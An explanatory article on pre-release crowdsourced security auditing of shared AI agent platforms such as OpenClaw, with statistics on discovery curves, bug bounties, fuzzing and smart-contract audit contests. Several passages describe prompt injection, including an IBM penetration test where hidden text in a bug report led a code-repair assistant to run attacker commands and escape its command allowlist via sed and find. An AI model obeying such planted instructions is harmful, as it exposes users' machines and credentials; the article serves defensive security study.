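# Crowdsourced vulnerability hunting in shared AI tools before release

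## What is being tested, by whom and at what stage

In crowdsourced vulnerability hunting, a software project invites many outsiders to search its code, or the running program, for mistakes that an attacker could use. This usually happens after release, when a company offers money or credit for each valid find. A project can also invite outsiders earlier, while it can still hold a version back, and the case for doing so is stronger when many people and companies depend on the program. Within about a year, that many came to depend on the shared programs that run AI agents.

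Suppose a team is about to ship a new version of a shared AI tool, along with several hundred add-ons by outside developers. A hundred volunteers spend two weeks looking for security flaws and find forty that are confirmed. They may have found nearly every flaw, or only those that any competent person would have noticed, with the harder ones still there. The team should fix the forty in either case, but the decision to ship depends on what remains, and the team can't tell that from the number found.

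Much therefore depends on how many of the forty flaws were easy. An easy flaw is one that any single auditor is likely to find. An auditor here is anyone who searches for flaws, paid or unpaid, with or without AI tools. Ease is unrelated to severity, so even a flaw that gives an attacker control of the whole computer can be easy to find.

### The platform and its plugins

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it act on a computer. A platform is the shared program that runs agents and loads plugins, which are add-ons, often by outside authors, that give the platform new abilities. OpenClaw is an open-source platform that works as a personal assistant on the user's own devices. The term "plugins" here includes what OpenClaw's developers call "skills". Peter Steinberger started OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025. By late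 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), the project had about 388,000 stars (bookmarks by users of the code-hosting site) and 81,000 forks (copies that other people can change).

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenClaw handles a request. A message arrives through a channel such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The central module, the gateway, gathers the chat history and the skills and tools the agent may use, and passes them to a language model. If the model selects a tool, the platform runs it and adds the result to the material, and the cycle repeats until the task is complete or fails.

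Small programming mistakes matter more in this design than in most software. The agent can run commands on the computer, typically with all the rights of the person who installed it. It holds passwords and keys to mail accounts, cloud storage and company systems. It also reads text from strangers in web pages, files and photographs, any of which may contain a prompt injection. This is text that an attacker has planted so that the model treats it as an instruction. OpenClaw conceded in a spring 2026 blog post that nothing with such powers is safe by default.

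Eykholt's team at IBM Research attacked an assistant that repairs bugs in code on GitHub. Anyone who could file a bug report could hide instructions in a link with no visible text, which the model would read but a person wouldn't notice. Once the project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, it would run commands chosen by the attacker. The developers had allowed only a fixed list of commands that they considered harmless, but two of them, *sed* and *find*, have little-known options that start other programs. The testers used these options to take control of the assistant's working environment, and from there they reached storage that held copies of the code of other subscribed projects.

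### Flawed platforms, flawed plugins and malicious plugins

A flaw in the platform exposes everyone who runs the affected version in the affected way, and the maintainers can fix it once for all of them. For example, the security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.22. In setup mode, these versions could load untrusted plugins from a workspace, so a person with limited access could trigger actions they weren't authorized to take.

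A plugin written in good faith can also contain a mistake that exposes the people who installed it. OpenClaw's connections to the chat services Slack and Zalo had the sort of mistake one would expect in such add-ons. GitLab's *GHSA-275c-xpvc-jgfw* (2026) records that when an operator replaced the secret that incoming messages must carry, the old secret could keep working for a while. Repairing an outside plugin is up to its author, who may be slow or may have moved on.

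A malicious plugin does what its author intended, so it contains no mistake. OpenClaw gives an installed plugin the same trust as any other program on the machine and expects it to read files and run commands. A report that a plugin can read the user's files therefore describes normal operation, even if the author wrote it to steal them. Similarly, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the main public catalogue of vulnerabilities, do not count deliberately malicious code of a general kind as a vulnerability, although a legitimate product that somebody has tampered with may count. GitHub issues malware advisories as a separate category.

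Flawed and malicious plugins can both expose a user's password, but auditing them involves different work. A volunteer looking for mistakes can use the author's stated purpose as a guide to what the code should do, but that guide is worthless if the author is malicious. A malicious plugin also needs to be removed rather than patched. A single total that mixes the two kinds would be hard to interpret.

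### Testing code and testing a model's behaviour

Testing the code means checking whether the program enforces its own rules. Testing a model means checking how it responds to various inputs, such as whether it produces dangerous instructions or how often it follows a planted command. The two kinds of testing need different skills, and a developer may want their findings reported through different channels. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared twelve systems for reporting problems with AI and found that they drew the boundaries between types of problem inconsistently. Google's reward program for vulnerabilities accepts three of its four categories of prompt attack and directs complaints about content elsewhere, while OpenAI has one form for content and another for vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* uses "flaw" for all such problems, whereas in software security the word usually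 means a vulnerability.

In an agent platform, the two meet at the guards between the model and the machine. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* sets out whom and what the software trusts, and therefore what counts as a vulnerability. The project's maintainers dismiss reports that show only that someone can talk the model into something. A valid report must also show a way past a policy, a login or a sandbox (an enclosure that limits what a program can touch). An advisory in OSV, a public vulnerability database, describes a flaw that did qualify. OpenClaw was supposed to stop the agent from changing the software's own settings, but it blocked only the changes on an incomplete list. The maintainers rated the flaw as high severity because they do not trust the model, and this guard was the boundary between it and the operator's configuration. They replaced the list with a short list of permitted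 changes.

People can reasonably disagree about where such a boundary belongs. OpenClaw runs commands on the host computer without asking by default, and its maintainers call that a deliberate choice. Eykholt and colleagues point out that an injected instruction could in theory make the agent rewrite its own configuration and switch off its defences. They regard this as a consequence of the agent's power to act as the user, not as an ordinary bug. Under the CVE Program's rules, insecure default settings should generally count as vulnerabilities unless they are well documented and widely known. The same behaviour can be a valid finding in one audit and a dismissed report in another, so two audits with different trust models can't be compared by their totals.

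### From a report to a public record

The CVE Program essentially defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to violate an explicit or implicit security policy, harming a system's secrecy, integrity or availability. An auditor submits a report, which is a claim that nobody has yet checked. The maintainers then triage the report by deciding whether it is true, new, within scope and serious, and who must act on it. The validity rate is the share of reports that turn out to describe real vulnerabilities.

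A duplicate is a report of something that another person has already reported. Triage doesn't catch every duplicate. For example, GitLab (2026) lists an OpenClaw advisory, about unlimited guessing at weak secrets, that was a second record of the same vulnerability. Even when triage catches them all, counting vulnerabilities requires rules. Under the CVE rules, problems that a developer can fix independently should count separately, and products that share the same faulty code get one entry.

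The project writes an advisory for a confirmed vulnerability, which is a record in its own security system, and publishes it if it accepts the finding and wants users to know. The advisory normally includes a severity score, commonly from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how an attacker gets in, what access the attack requires and how much damage it can do. A CVE identifier is a separate entry number in the shared international catalogue, and only authorised organisations can assign one. Socket, a software-security company, reported on a request that cited more than 200 OpenClaw advisories from roughly three weeks and listed 170 that had no CVE identifier.

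The finder and the project usually follow coordinated disclosure, keeping the details private until a fix is ready and then publishing them on an agreed date. OpenClaw asks auditors to write to a private address and post nothing before the fix, and it offers public credit to those who want it.

### When outsiders can look

The earliest opportunity for testing is a closed preview, in which a few invited people get a version that nobody else can see. The IBM test took this form, although the assistant was already in operation. The testers worked on an isolated copy, so they could attack it freely without disturbing customers. They also had the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and the diagram saved them time. The drawback of such a small group is that nobody tries the attacks its members don't think of.

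The release candidate comes later, and is the version that a team will ship unless someone finds a significant bug. A team can freeze it, so that all the auditors examine the same code, and can open it to everyone. WordPress, a web-publishing program that also depends on thousands of outside plugins, has done something close to this for years. It doubles its payments for vulnerabilities in new code from the first beta (a test version that may still change) to the final release candidate. WordPress' *First major release of 2025* (2025) repeated the offer for a beta with more than 370 enhancements and 520 bug fixes. WordPress (2023) explained that old code earns no bonus because the purpose is to stop new mistakes from reaching users. Apple may add 50 percent to its payments for flaws unique to new code in its beta software.

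The bonus ends with the final release candidate because sometimes only a day or two then remains before release, and the team may not finish triage in time (WordPress, 2019). This limits what a crowd of volunteers can contribute late in testing, since even a valid report may not be reviewed before release if many others are ahead of it.

A release candidate is also not yet in real use. In its call for testers for version 7.1, WordPress (2026) asked people not to install the beta on any website that matters, and it repeated the warning for the release candidate. Volunteers therefore test clean installations, without the odd settings, forgotten accounts and unforeseen combinations of plugins that build up in real use, and they will tend to miss flaws that appear only under those conditions. Attackers can also download the candidate. They have few targets while hardly anyone runs the new code,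 but they can save the flaws they find until launch day, and some of those flaws may also affect the version already in use.

An open contest lets anyone search the code for flaws during a fixed period and compete for prize money, a format familiar from blockchain software about to launch. After release, the usual method is a bug bounty, a standing offer of money or credit for valid reports. Auditors can then study the software as people really use it, but every flaw they find has already been putting those people at risk. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied 35 public bounty programs on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* and typically saw a burst of finds within weeks of a program's launch, which can come years after the code went into service.

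### The claim about eyeballs

The best-known argument for a large crowd comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, who wrote about the volunteers behind the Linux operating system in *Release Early, Release Often*. His maxim is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow," meaning that a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody. He reasoned that each newcomer uses the program differently and brings different tools, so a bug that stumps its author may be easy for one of them. Linus Torvalds, Linux's creator, added that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands it, and that finding it is the harder part.

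Raymond argued that if the maxim were false, a system as complex as Linux should at some point have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs, yet Linux worked. That is a fair argument about crashes, which users notice because their work stops. But a vulnerability can sit in a program for years without affecting anyone who uses it normally, so a system that runs smoothly is weak evidence that the crowd has found its security flaws. Raymond also held that duplicated work was almost never a problem, partly because Linux was released so often, at times more than once a day, that fixes reached everyone before many people could run into the same bug. A frozen release candidate keeps its easy flaws for the whole audit, so each new volunteer can find them again.

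Most of the public data for testing the maxim come from software already in use. One reason is that the CVE rules advise against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never publicly available, so a flaw found in a closed preview may leave no public record. The large recent numbers also come mainly from released programs. WordPress, for example, had received 20 to 30 reports a month for a decade but got 773 in August 2026, according to its *The Core Security Initiative*. Developers, users and earlier auditors have usually removed many of the easy flaws from code that has been in service for years. New code still contains them, so a crowd seeing it for the first time will probably report many flaws whether or not it finds the hard ones.

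## Why more auditors find more flaws, and why the gains shrink

The number of flaws a crowd finds depends on its size and on how hard each flaw is to spot. Suppose that a single auditor finds flaw *i* with probability pᵢ in the time available, and so misses it with probability 1 − pᵢ. If two auditors work independently, both miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)². All of *n* auditors miss it with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding up these chances for every flaw in the program gives the number of different flaws that *n* auditors should find on average:

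S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

S(n) plotted against the number of auditors is called a discovery curve. It keeps rising as long as the program has flaws that someone could find, so Raymond was right that more eyeballs help. But each auditor adds less than the one before, because earlier auditors have probably found most of what a newcomer is likely to notice.

### A program with fifty flaws

Imagine a program with forty easy flaws, each of which an auditor finds with probability 0.2, and ten hard ones with probability 0.005. The formula gives these averages:

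| Auditors | Easy flaws found (of 40) | Hard flaws found (of 10) | New flaws expected from one more auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 0.05 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 35.7 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 40.0 | 2.2 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 40.0 | 6.3 | 0.02 |

Ten auditors should find about 36 flaws, nearly all of them easy. Fifty auditors should find about 42, and 200 should find about 46, with almost four of the ten hard flaws still in the program. About ten auditors are enough to find nine-tenths of the easy flaws, but the team would need about 460 to expect to find nine of the ten hard ones.

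Early results are almost no help in estimating how many hard flaws there are or how hard they are to find. If the program had no hard flaws, ten auditors would find 35.7 flaws on average instead of 36.2. Luck typically moves the total by about two flaws in either direction, so nobody could detect a difference of half a flaw. If each auditor's chance of finding a given hard flaw were 0.001 instead of 0.005, the average after ten auditors would drop only from 36.2 to 35.8. Two hundred auditors, however, would then find about two of the ten hard flaws instead of six.

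The slowdown that follows is only slightly more useful for judging whether a program has hard flaws. By the twentieth auditor, the crowd has found nearly all the easy flaws, and new finds almost stop. The next thirty auditors would find an average of 1.7 new flaws in the program with ten hard flaws and 0.5 in a program with none, so a team that sees one or two new finds can't tell which program it has.

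Each auditor finds about eight flaws, so two hundred auditors would submit about 1,600 correct reports of 46 different flaws. Increasing the crowd from fifty to two hundred would add about 1,200 correct reports but only four new flaws.

Similar curves can describe human searchers. In *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, Nielsen and Landauer (1993) examined eleven studies in which users or expert evaluators looked for design faults in a product. The number of problems detected fitted a Poisson process, a standard model of random events. Usability problems differ from vulnerabilities, but the result suggests that the approach isn't limited to searches by machines.

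Using one average probability for all the flaws makes the formula greatly overstate how many the auditors will find, because the easy flaws pull the average up. In the fifty-flaw program, twenty auditors would find 40.5 flaws and fifty auditors would find 42.2. If every flaw had the average probability of 0.161, twenty auditors would find 48.5 and fifty would find practically all of them. This is one reason why estimates of undiscovered flaws are so often too low.

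### More people or more hours

Real programs presumably have flaws of every grade between glaring and nearly invisible. Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999), in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, modelled a large program with many such bugs. The chance that a particular bug survives *t* random tests is e^(−Et), where E is the share of tests that the bug affects. For small probabilities this is nearly equal to (1 − p)ⁿ. If a program had only one bug, the risk that the next test fails would therefore drop exponentially. But measurements on IBM's mainframe operating systems had shown a much slower decline, roughly as k/t, where k is a constant. Brady, Anderson and Ball proved that the exponential curves for the individual bugs add up to this slower decline over a wide range of *t*.

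Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, gives an intuitive explanation of why the gains shrink. Ten minutes of testing might reveal a bug that causes a failure every ten minutes on average, and half an hour might, with luck, reveal one that does so every 42 minutes. After a million hours, testers should have found the bugs that typically cause a failure within a million hours, but rarer ones remain. Engineers therefore have to test a large system for at least about 10,000 hours to make it run that long between failures.

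A rate of k/t means that each doubling of the testing time brings the same number of new bugs. If testers find seven new bugs between day 10 and day 20, they will need until day 40 to find another seven and until day 80 for seven more. Brady and colleagues intended the result to cover any consistently defined type of bug, including those that leak secrets, provided there are enough of them for the statistics to work, which excludes a small plugin with three vulnerabilities.

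So far, every hour of testing has been treated as equally useful, but Brady and colleagues point out that testers concentrate on a program's expected uses or on what they know best. Suppose a team spends all its time on one-tenth of a program. That tenth ends up as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests on the whole program, while the other nine-tenths stay as unreliable as before. The team sees failures become rare but has learned very little about how the program will behave for anyone who uses it differently. Brady and colleagues wrote that important bugs often turn up quite quickly when a new tester takes over, but they based this on their own experience in software development and presented no measurements.

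Maillart and colleagues applied the theory to bug bounties and took it to mean that each tester brings a unique environment. This environment can include the tester's knowledge and habits as well as their tools and computer. On this view, a second tester adds more than a second week from the first, who will mostly repeat what they have already tried.

An extreme case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a flaw lies in code for an obscure message format. One auditor in forty knows the format and has a 0.2 chance of finding the flaw in a two-week audit, and the others have no chance. The average probability is 0.005, the same as for the hard flaws above. Two hundred randomly chosen auditors have about a 63 percent chance of finding the flaw if each spends two weeks on the program. One randomly chosen auditor who spends the same total time, 400 weeks, has a 2.5 percent chance, which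 is the chance that this auditor knows the format.

Five auditors with the expertise a flaw calls for would have a 67 percent chance of finding it, slightly better than two hundred auditors chosen at random. If a team knows what expertise its undiscovered flaws call for, it should invite a few specialists. Usually it doesn't know, and a large, varied crowd can cover many possibilities at once.

Brady and colleagues also recommended that testers work in parallel instead of one after another, because each then finds bugs more often. On a frozen release candidate, though, many of the bugs they find will be duplicates.

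A large crowd may make up for a lack of skill, but how far is debatable. Anderson considers a commercial product that a few dozen employees test with access to the source code, and that tens of thousands of outsiders then try without it. Even if every bug were a hundred times harder for the outsiders to find, their combined effort would soon exceed that of the employees. This argument holds only if every outsider has some chance of hitting every bug, which is doubtful for vulnerabilities that normal use never triggers.

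Anderson cautions against assuming that all users test equally well. In the early 2000s, Windows and GNU/Linux each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps ten to twenty times as many users. If all users were equally good testers, Windows should have been ten to twenty times as reliable, but it clearly wasn't. He supposed that Linux had made up the gap through better initial code and more effective testing. People who restart the computer after a crash and wouldn't know how to report a bug add little to testing.

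### Evidence from bug bounties

Bug bounty records allow a partial check on these ideas, though only for software already in use. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 programs on HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other organisations, using data up to February 2016. After a burst of discoveries at launch, the discovery rate fell roughly as t^−0.4, where *t* is the time since the program began. A program ten times as old as another would thus have about 40 percent of the younger program's discovery rate.

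This decline is slower than k/t, which would leave only 10 percent. But the two aren't directly comparable, because *t* in the bounty data is calendar time, not the amount of testing. Companies keep changing their software while a bounty runs, and new auditors keep joining. A two-week audit of a frozen release candidate has no new code to introduce more easy flaws, so the rate of new finds could fall faster.

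The rate may also fall because auditors leave. A new bounty offers easy flaws that nobody has claimed yet, which gives people a reason to abandon an older one. Maillart's team found that existing programs received fewer reports when new ones launched. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, objected that cause and effect could run the other way, because companies may sign up when they see existing programs receiving many reports.

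Sridhar and Ng had a larger dataset from HackerOne, with more than 50,000 valid reports between August 2014 and January 2020. They used the number of publicly reported data breaches in the preceding nine months to predict how many new bounty programs would start. News of breaches may persuade companies to launch a bounty, but it shouldn't directly change how many flaws auditors find at other companies. They detected no statistically significant effect of new programs on old ones, but their estimate was imprecise, so a moderate number of auditors may still have left the old programs. Ng also worked for HackerOne, which benefits if its customers believe they don't compete for auditors.

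Sridhar and Ng also found that programs receive fewer valid reports as they age. A program at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer reports a month than one at the 25th percentile, while the median program received four. In their main analysis, this effect was statistically significant only when they compared each program with itself over time, which is arguably the fairer comparison. They had no measure of how many systems each company opened to auditors. Companies may add systems with new flaws as a program matures, so the decline for unchanged software could be steeper than they estimated.

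Maillart's team also compared programs by the size of their crowds. The number of bounties was proportional to the number of auditors raised to the power 1.10, so a program with twice as many auditors had about 2.14 times as many bounties. Sridhar and Ng cite this result as support for Raymond's maxim. The result seems to imply that auditors become more productive as others join them. That can't happen in the basic model, where doubling the crowd at most doubles the number of different flaws found.

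The comparison is between different programs, though, and larger or more popular targets attract more auditors. A company with four times as much software may have four times as many flaws and draw four times as many auditors. In the fifty-flaw program, ten auditors find 36 flaws on average. In a program with 160 easy and 40 hard flaws, forty auditors find 167. The second program has four times as many auditors, and they find 4.6 times as many flaws, so the exponent that links the two programs is 1.10.

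Yet in both programs every auditor worked alone and the returns were shrinking. If thirty more auditors had joined the smaller program, its total would have risen from 36 to 42. The exponent of 1.10 is therefore not evidence that a team can get proportional gains, let alone larger ones, by inviting more people to audit the same software. Testing this would require varying the number of auditors while keeping the software the same.

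In the same data, the chance that one person makes a *k*-th find in a program fell as k^−1.85, so a second find was about 28 percent as likely as a first and a tenth about 1.4 percent as likely. People may soon use up what their own knowledge and tools can reveal, or many may look briefly, report one flaw and move on to a newer program. The pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

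Some auditors keep going after others stop. The top 7 percent account for nearly 40 percent of valid submissions, according to a figure Sridhar and Ng quote. Headcount is therefore a rough measure of a crowd's effort, because someone who makes one report counts the same as someone who persists.

### Evidence from automated testing

Automated testing allows a cleaner experiment, because researchers can keep the method the same and vary only the effort. In one form of it, fuzzing, a tool called a fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs, many of them malformed, and records which ones make it crash. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) analysed data from two popular fuzzers that tested almost three hundred open-source programs over more than four years of processor time.

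The researchers expressed effort as a number of machines, but they rescaled the timings of ordinary runs rather than running the tests on thousands of computers. They assumed that twice as many machines would try twice as many inputs per minute, and that the machines would share every useful input immediately and with no overhead.

On these assumptions, doubling the number of machines halves the time needed to find the same flaws. For a standard set of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But each additional flaw requires exponentially more machines. In eight-minute runs on the same programs, 32 times as many machines found only about four more vulnerabilities.

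Böhme and Falk explain this with the formula at the start of this section, using *n* for the number of random inputs instead of auditors. They simulated programs whose flaws varied enormously in how hard they were to find, from a few that almost any run would hit to many that hardly any would. With a thousand such flaws, each doubling of the machines added about the same number of new finds, much as Brady's theory predicts. The pattern disappears if all the flaws are equally hard to find or if there is only one.

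A team that fears one disastrous vulnerability more than many minor ones cares most about the chance of finding that single flaw. Fifty auditors have a 22 percent chance of finding a given hard flaw in the fifty-flaw program, and a hundred have a 39 percent chance, so doubling the crowd nearly doubles the chance. The total number of flaws found grows slowly after the first few dozen auditors because the easy ones have already been found, but later auditors add almost as much to the chance of finding each hard flaw as the first ones did.

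Some programs didn't follow the pattern. Böhme and Falk also measured how much of a program's code the fuzzer had reached, since it can't find a flaw in code that never runs. In Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines reached no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. In the software library LibXML2, progress unexpectedly sped up, and a three-month run showed two phases of steady growth. A flattening curve may therefore mean the fuzzer is stuck, and the curve can rise again once the fuzzer gets past the obstacle.

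They advised building better fuzzers, because adding machines to a search that has stopped finding vulnerabilities achieves little. They also noted that a small amount of fuzzing finds most of the vulnerabilities in a program nobody has fuzzed before. Some of the flaws that human auditors report are also easy to find. Sridhar and Ng observe that scanners, programs that look for known types of mistake, can find some vulnerabilities with almost no effort, while others require hours of work to map a network and learn who has which rights. A team that runs such tools before inviting volunteers would save them from reporting much of what a machine can find.

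### How far the assumptions hold for people

The fuzzing model's assumption that flaws differ widely in difficulty carries over better than its other assumptions. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) hired thirty developers to review a web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. If nine in ten reviewers could spot each vulnerability, about fourteen of the thirty should have found them all, so at least some must have been a good deal harder than that. But seven vulnerabilities are too few to confirm the spread of difficulty that Böhme and Falk assumed, with a few very easy flaws and a long tail of very hard ones.

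The assumption that each flaw has a fixed probability of being found fits human auditors less well than it fits simple fuzzing. In the simplest kind of fuzzing, every random input has the same chance of hitting a given flaw. Auditors read code with a purpose, and one discovery can suggest where to look for the next. Anderson gives the example of the special processors that banks use to protect PINs, which had received little attention from outsiders for about twenty years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more. The probability of finding a whole family of flaws had risen at once, and a curve fitted to the earlier years would not have predicted the rise.

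A crowd can gain in this way only if its members learn of each other's discoveries, and usually they don't. Bounty programs pay only the first person to report a flaw, and Sridhar and Ng found little or no coordination among auditors to avoid duplicates. Coordinated disclosure also delays the sharing of details. Sharing matters in automated testing too. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers of a type that learns from inputs that reach new code. When the fuzzers didn't share those inputs, they did little better than 32 fuzzers that learned nothing.

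Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Auditors who took the same courses and use the same tools will tend to overlook the same flaws, and those who rely on the same AI model may do so too. Suppose the two hundred auditors in the example consisted of twenty groups of ten, and all the members of a group noticed the same flaws. The crowd would then find only as many flaws as twenty independent auditors, an average of one of the ten hard flaws instead of six. A team can reduce the overlap by assigning auditors to different parts of the program, but this helps only if the people assigned to each part have some chance of finding its hard flaws.

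## Open audit contests before launch

Blockchain projects have held hundreds of contests in which a crowd searches a fixed version of a program for flaws, usually before launch. These contests are closer to a pre-release audit than bug bounties are, because bug bounties cover software that keeps changing during the search. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A smart contract is a program that runs on a blockchain, often with control over large sums of other people's money. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Inconsistent State Update Vulnerabilities in Smart Contracts* that developers can hardly repair a smart contract once it is running. A flaw that survives until launch can therefore be very expensive, so projects have a strong reason to pay for a search beforehand.

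The largest record comes from Code4rena, which introduced the format in 2021. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Code4rena ran more than 450 audits. Its home page at one point listed 418 audits and 25,152 unique findings, of which 1,365, or about 5 percent, were high-severity. Li and colleagues extracted nearly the same number of high-severity findings, 1,361, from 352 contests held between April 2021 and October 2024. The total for all severities is much less certain. Zhang and colleagues extracted 7,711 findings from 388 reports, or about 20 per report, while the home page figures work out to about 60 per audit.

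Zellic, a security firm that sells private audits, bought Code4rena in 2024 (The Block, *Zellic acquires Paradigm-backed smart contract audit platform Code4rena*). Code4rena announced in 2026 that it was closing. Immunefi, another contest operator, is taking on its bounty customers, according to TodayOnChain's *Immunefi to absorb Code4rena bug bounty customers after shutdown decision*, and its auditors, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena’s ‘wardens’*.

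### From frozen code to payment

Under Code4rena's 2026 rules, a project put up a prize pool and handed over all its code and documentation at least two business days before the contest started. It agreed not to fix anything until the contest ended, except serious flaws in code already in use.

Code4rena ran V12, an AI auditing tool from Zellic, on the code and usually published its findings within the first two days of the contest. Entrants could not earn money by reporting those findings again. Earlier contests opened with an hour-long race between automated tools, and entrants also earned nothing for repeating what the best tools had found.

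The search usually lasted one to three weeks, and Code4rena reported an average of more than a hundred entrants. They worked alone or in teams. Anyone who published a finding before the final report risked disqualification. A newcomer could submit only one report, or two after proving their identity and filing tax details, while people with a good record could submit ten or more. For programs written for Ethereum, the most widely used blockchain of this kind, a report of a serious flaw generally had to include a demonstration the judge could run.

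A finding was high severity if an attacker could steal, destroy or compromise assets by a realistic route. Assets included money, data, access rights and confidential information. Medium severity covered flaws that could disrupt the program or, under stated assumptions, leak value.

An independent judge decided which reports were valid and how serious they were. Judges had to have found at least three high-severity flaws in earlier contests. They merged reports with the same root cause, so two attacks counted as one finding if one reasonable repair would stop both. The project and the entrants then had 48 hours to object before the judge made a final decision.

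Payment depended on how many people had found the same flaw. If *n* people reported a high-severity flaw, each received this many shares of the prize pool:

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

Under Code4rena's rules, the sole finder of a high-severity flaw got 10 shares before any bonus. Two finders got 4.25 shares each, and twenty got about 0.02 each. For medium-severity flaws, the starting figure was 3 shares instead of 10. The best report of each flaw also earned a 30 percent bonus. In one of Code4rena's worked examples, the only person to find a flaw earns $4,799, while a full report of an equally severe flaw that 19 people found earns about $17.

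The formula encouraged people to look for hard-to-find flaws, but it gave them little reason to report a flaw they expected everyone else to notice, especially if they could submit only one or two reports. The number of duplicate reports therefore probably understates how many people noticed an obvious flaw.

After judging, the project fixed the confirmed flaws. It could then pay for a smaller, closed contest in which selected entrants checked the fixes.

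Luna Tong, the chief executive of Zellic, explained in *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* that 96 percent of a standard prize pool went back to the project if nobody found a flaw of at least medium severity. The other 4 percent paid for the three best collections of minor problems, and the project paid the judge separately. Tong conceded elsewhere that such refunds make a contest less attractive to auditors. The effect should be greatest when earlier audits have already found most of a program's flaws, because entrants then have the most reason to expect no payment.

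### How much of the crowd a project needed

Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* (Joran Honig, 2024) analyses about three years of Code4rena reports, which name the people who found each serious flaw. For each contest, Honig computed the "coverage set", the smallest group of entrants who together had made every credited finding. The number of credited entrants almost doubled over the period, but the coverage set stayed about the same size.

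Nobody can identify a contest's coverage set until the contest is over, so a project can't avoid the apparent waste by skipping the contest and paying only those entrants. In Honig's illustration, the coverage set is ten of 100 entrants.

The size of the coverage set is also a poor guide to whether the extra entrants contributed anything. Suppose one entrant finds flaws A and B and another finds C, so the coverage set has two members. Two more people join, and one finds A, B and C while the other finds D. The coverage set still has two members, now the two newcomers, although the crowd has found a fourth flaw. New finds tend to enlarge the set, but a bigger crowd is also more likely to include people who each found many flaws, which tends to shrink it. If the size stays constant, these two effects may simply have cancelled out.

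This analysis leaves out flaws that everyone missed, so two contests can have coverage sets of the same size even if entrants found every flaw in one and half of them in the other.

Honig also examined how results build up as a project adds entrants one at a time, with nine points for a high-severity finding, three for a medium one and one for any other. Honig ranked the auditors with TrueSkill, a rating system designed for video games. When the most skilled were added first, the score climbed steeply and then flattened, much like a discovery curve, and contests typically had many more auditors than it took to reach that point. Without the best auditors the score dropped sharply, but the others still contributed a fair part of it.

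These curves probably make selection by skill look better than it would be in practice. Honig tested the ranking on the same contests it was based on, whereas a project choosing auditors in advance has only their earlier results. Only the shape of the curves is informative, since they have to rise (an additional entrant can't remove a finding) and always end at 100 percent of what the crowd found.

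Honig's figures for the best auditors are better evidence that contests leave flaws behind. For the ten highest-ranked auditors, Honig calculated the share of a contest's score that came from flaws one of them alone had found. The average was 8.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 7.1 to 10.8. A contest with five high-severity, ten medium and 25 minor findings would have a total score of 100, so 8.9 percent would be about one high-severity flaw.

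The 8.9 percent average overstates what a project should expect to lose if a top auditor doesn't take part, because Honig's program skipped every contest in which the auditor had no credited finding. The auditor never entered some of these contests, but may have searched in others and found nothing. If a top auditor found nothing in one contest in five, the average would fall to 7.2 percent. Honig also picked the ten auditors partly for their success in these same contests, and some of that success was probably luck, which would inflate the average further.

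Even a lower figure would suggest that the typical crowd had missed something, since otherwise one more expert could only have repeated what others reported. Honig therefore concluded that more people generally find more, despite the constant coverage set. A project can't pick the ideal group beforehand, and another skilled auditor will on average find something new. Honig also thought that many projects could get better value by selecting auditors for their skill, but warned against reading the analysis as a case for abolishing contests. As with the bounty data, every contest had a different program, so the analysis can't isolate the effect of a larger crowd.

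### Objections from an audit firm

In *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions* (Len, 2024), Runtime Verification, a company that sells private audits, argued against relying on contests alone. It said that people who report the same flaw share the prize, so when many report a minor one, each may get less than a dollar. Auditors therefore do best by looking for the kind of serious flaw they specialise in and then moving on to the next contest. Nobody is responsible for the parts of the code that look unpromising, and these may go unread.

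Len added that ten contests were running at the same time on the five main platforms, too many for any leading auditor to study properly. Four recent contests averaged 5,342 lines of code and lasted two or three weeks. Some contests might attract only junior auditors.

This account of the incentives is plausible, but Len gave no measurements of unread code. Contest records can't provide them either, because they don't show when someone read a file and found nothing wrong.

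Operators have tried to change the incentives. Code4rena reserved 10 percent of the main pool for the person with the most unique findings and another 10 percent for the person with the most valid findings, which rewards broad searches. Sherlock's *#1 in Audit Contests* promises one or two lead auditors in every contest. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* advises customers to be wary when a platform advertises exclusive access to top auditors, and to ask how many hours a week they will spend on the contest.

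Tong and Len also disagree about which method neglects the less promising code. In *Why We Acquired Code4rena*, Tong says the few experts in a private audit have limited time and must concentrate on the parts where a flaw would be catastrophic, while a crowd examines everything else. Len expects the crowd to skip the less promising code. Both companies had services to sell, and neither supported its claim with data on which code people had read.

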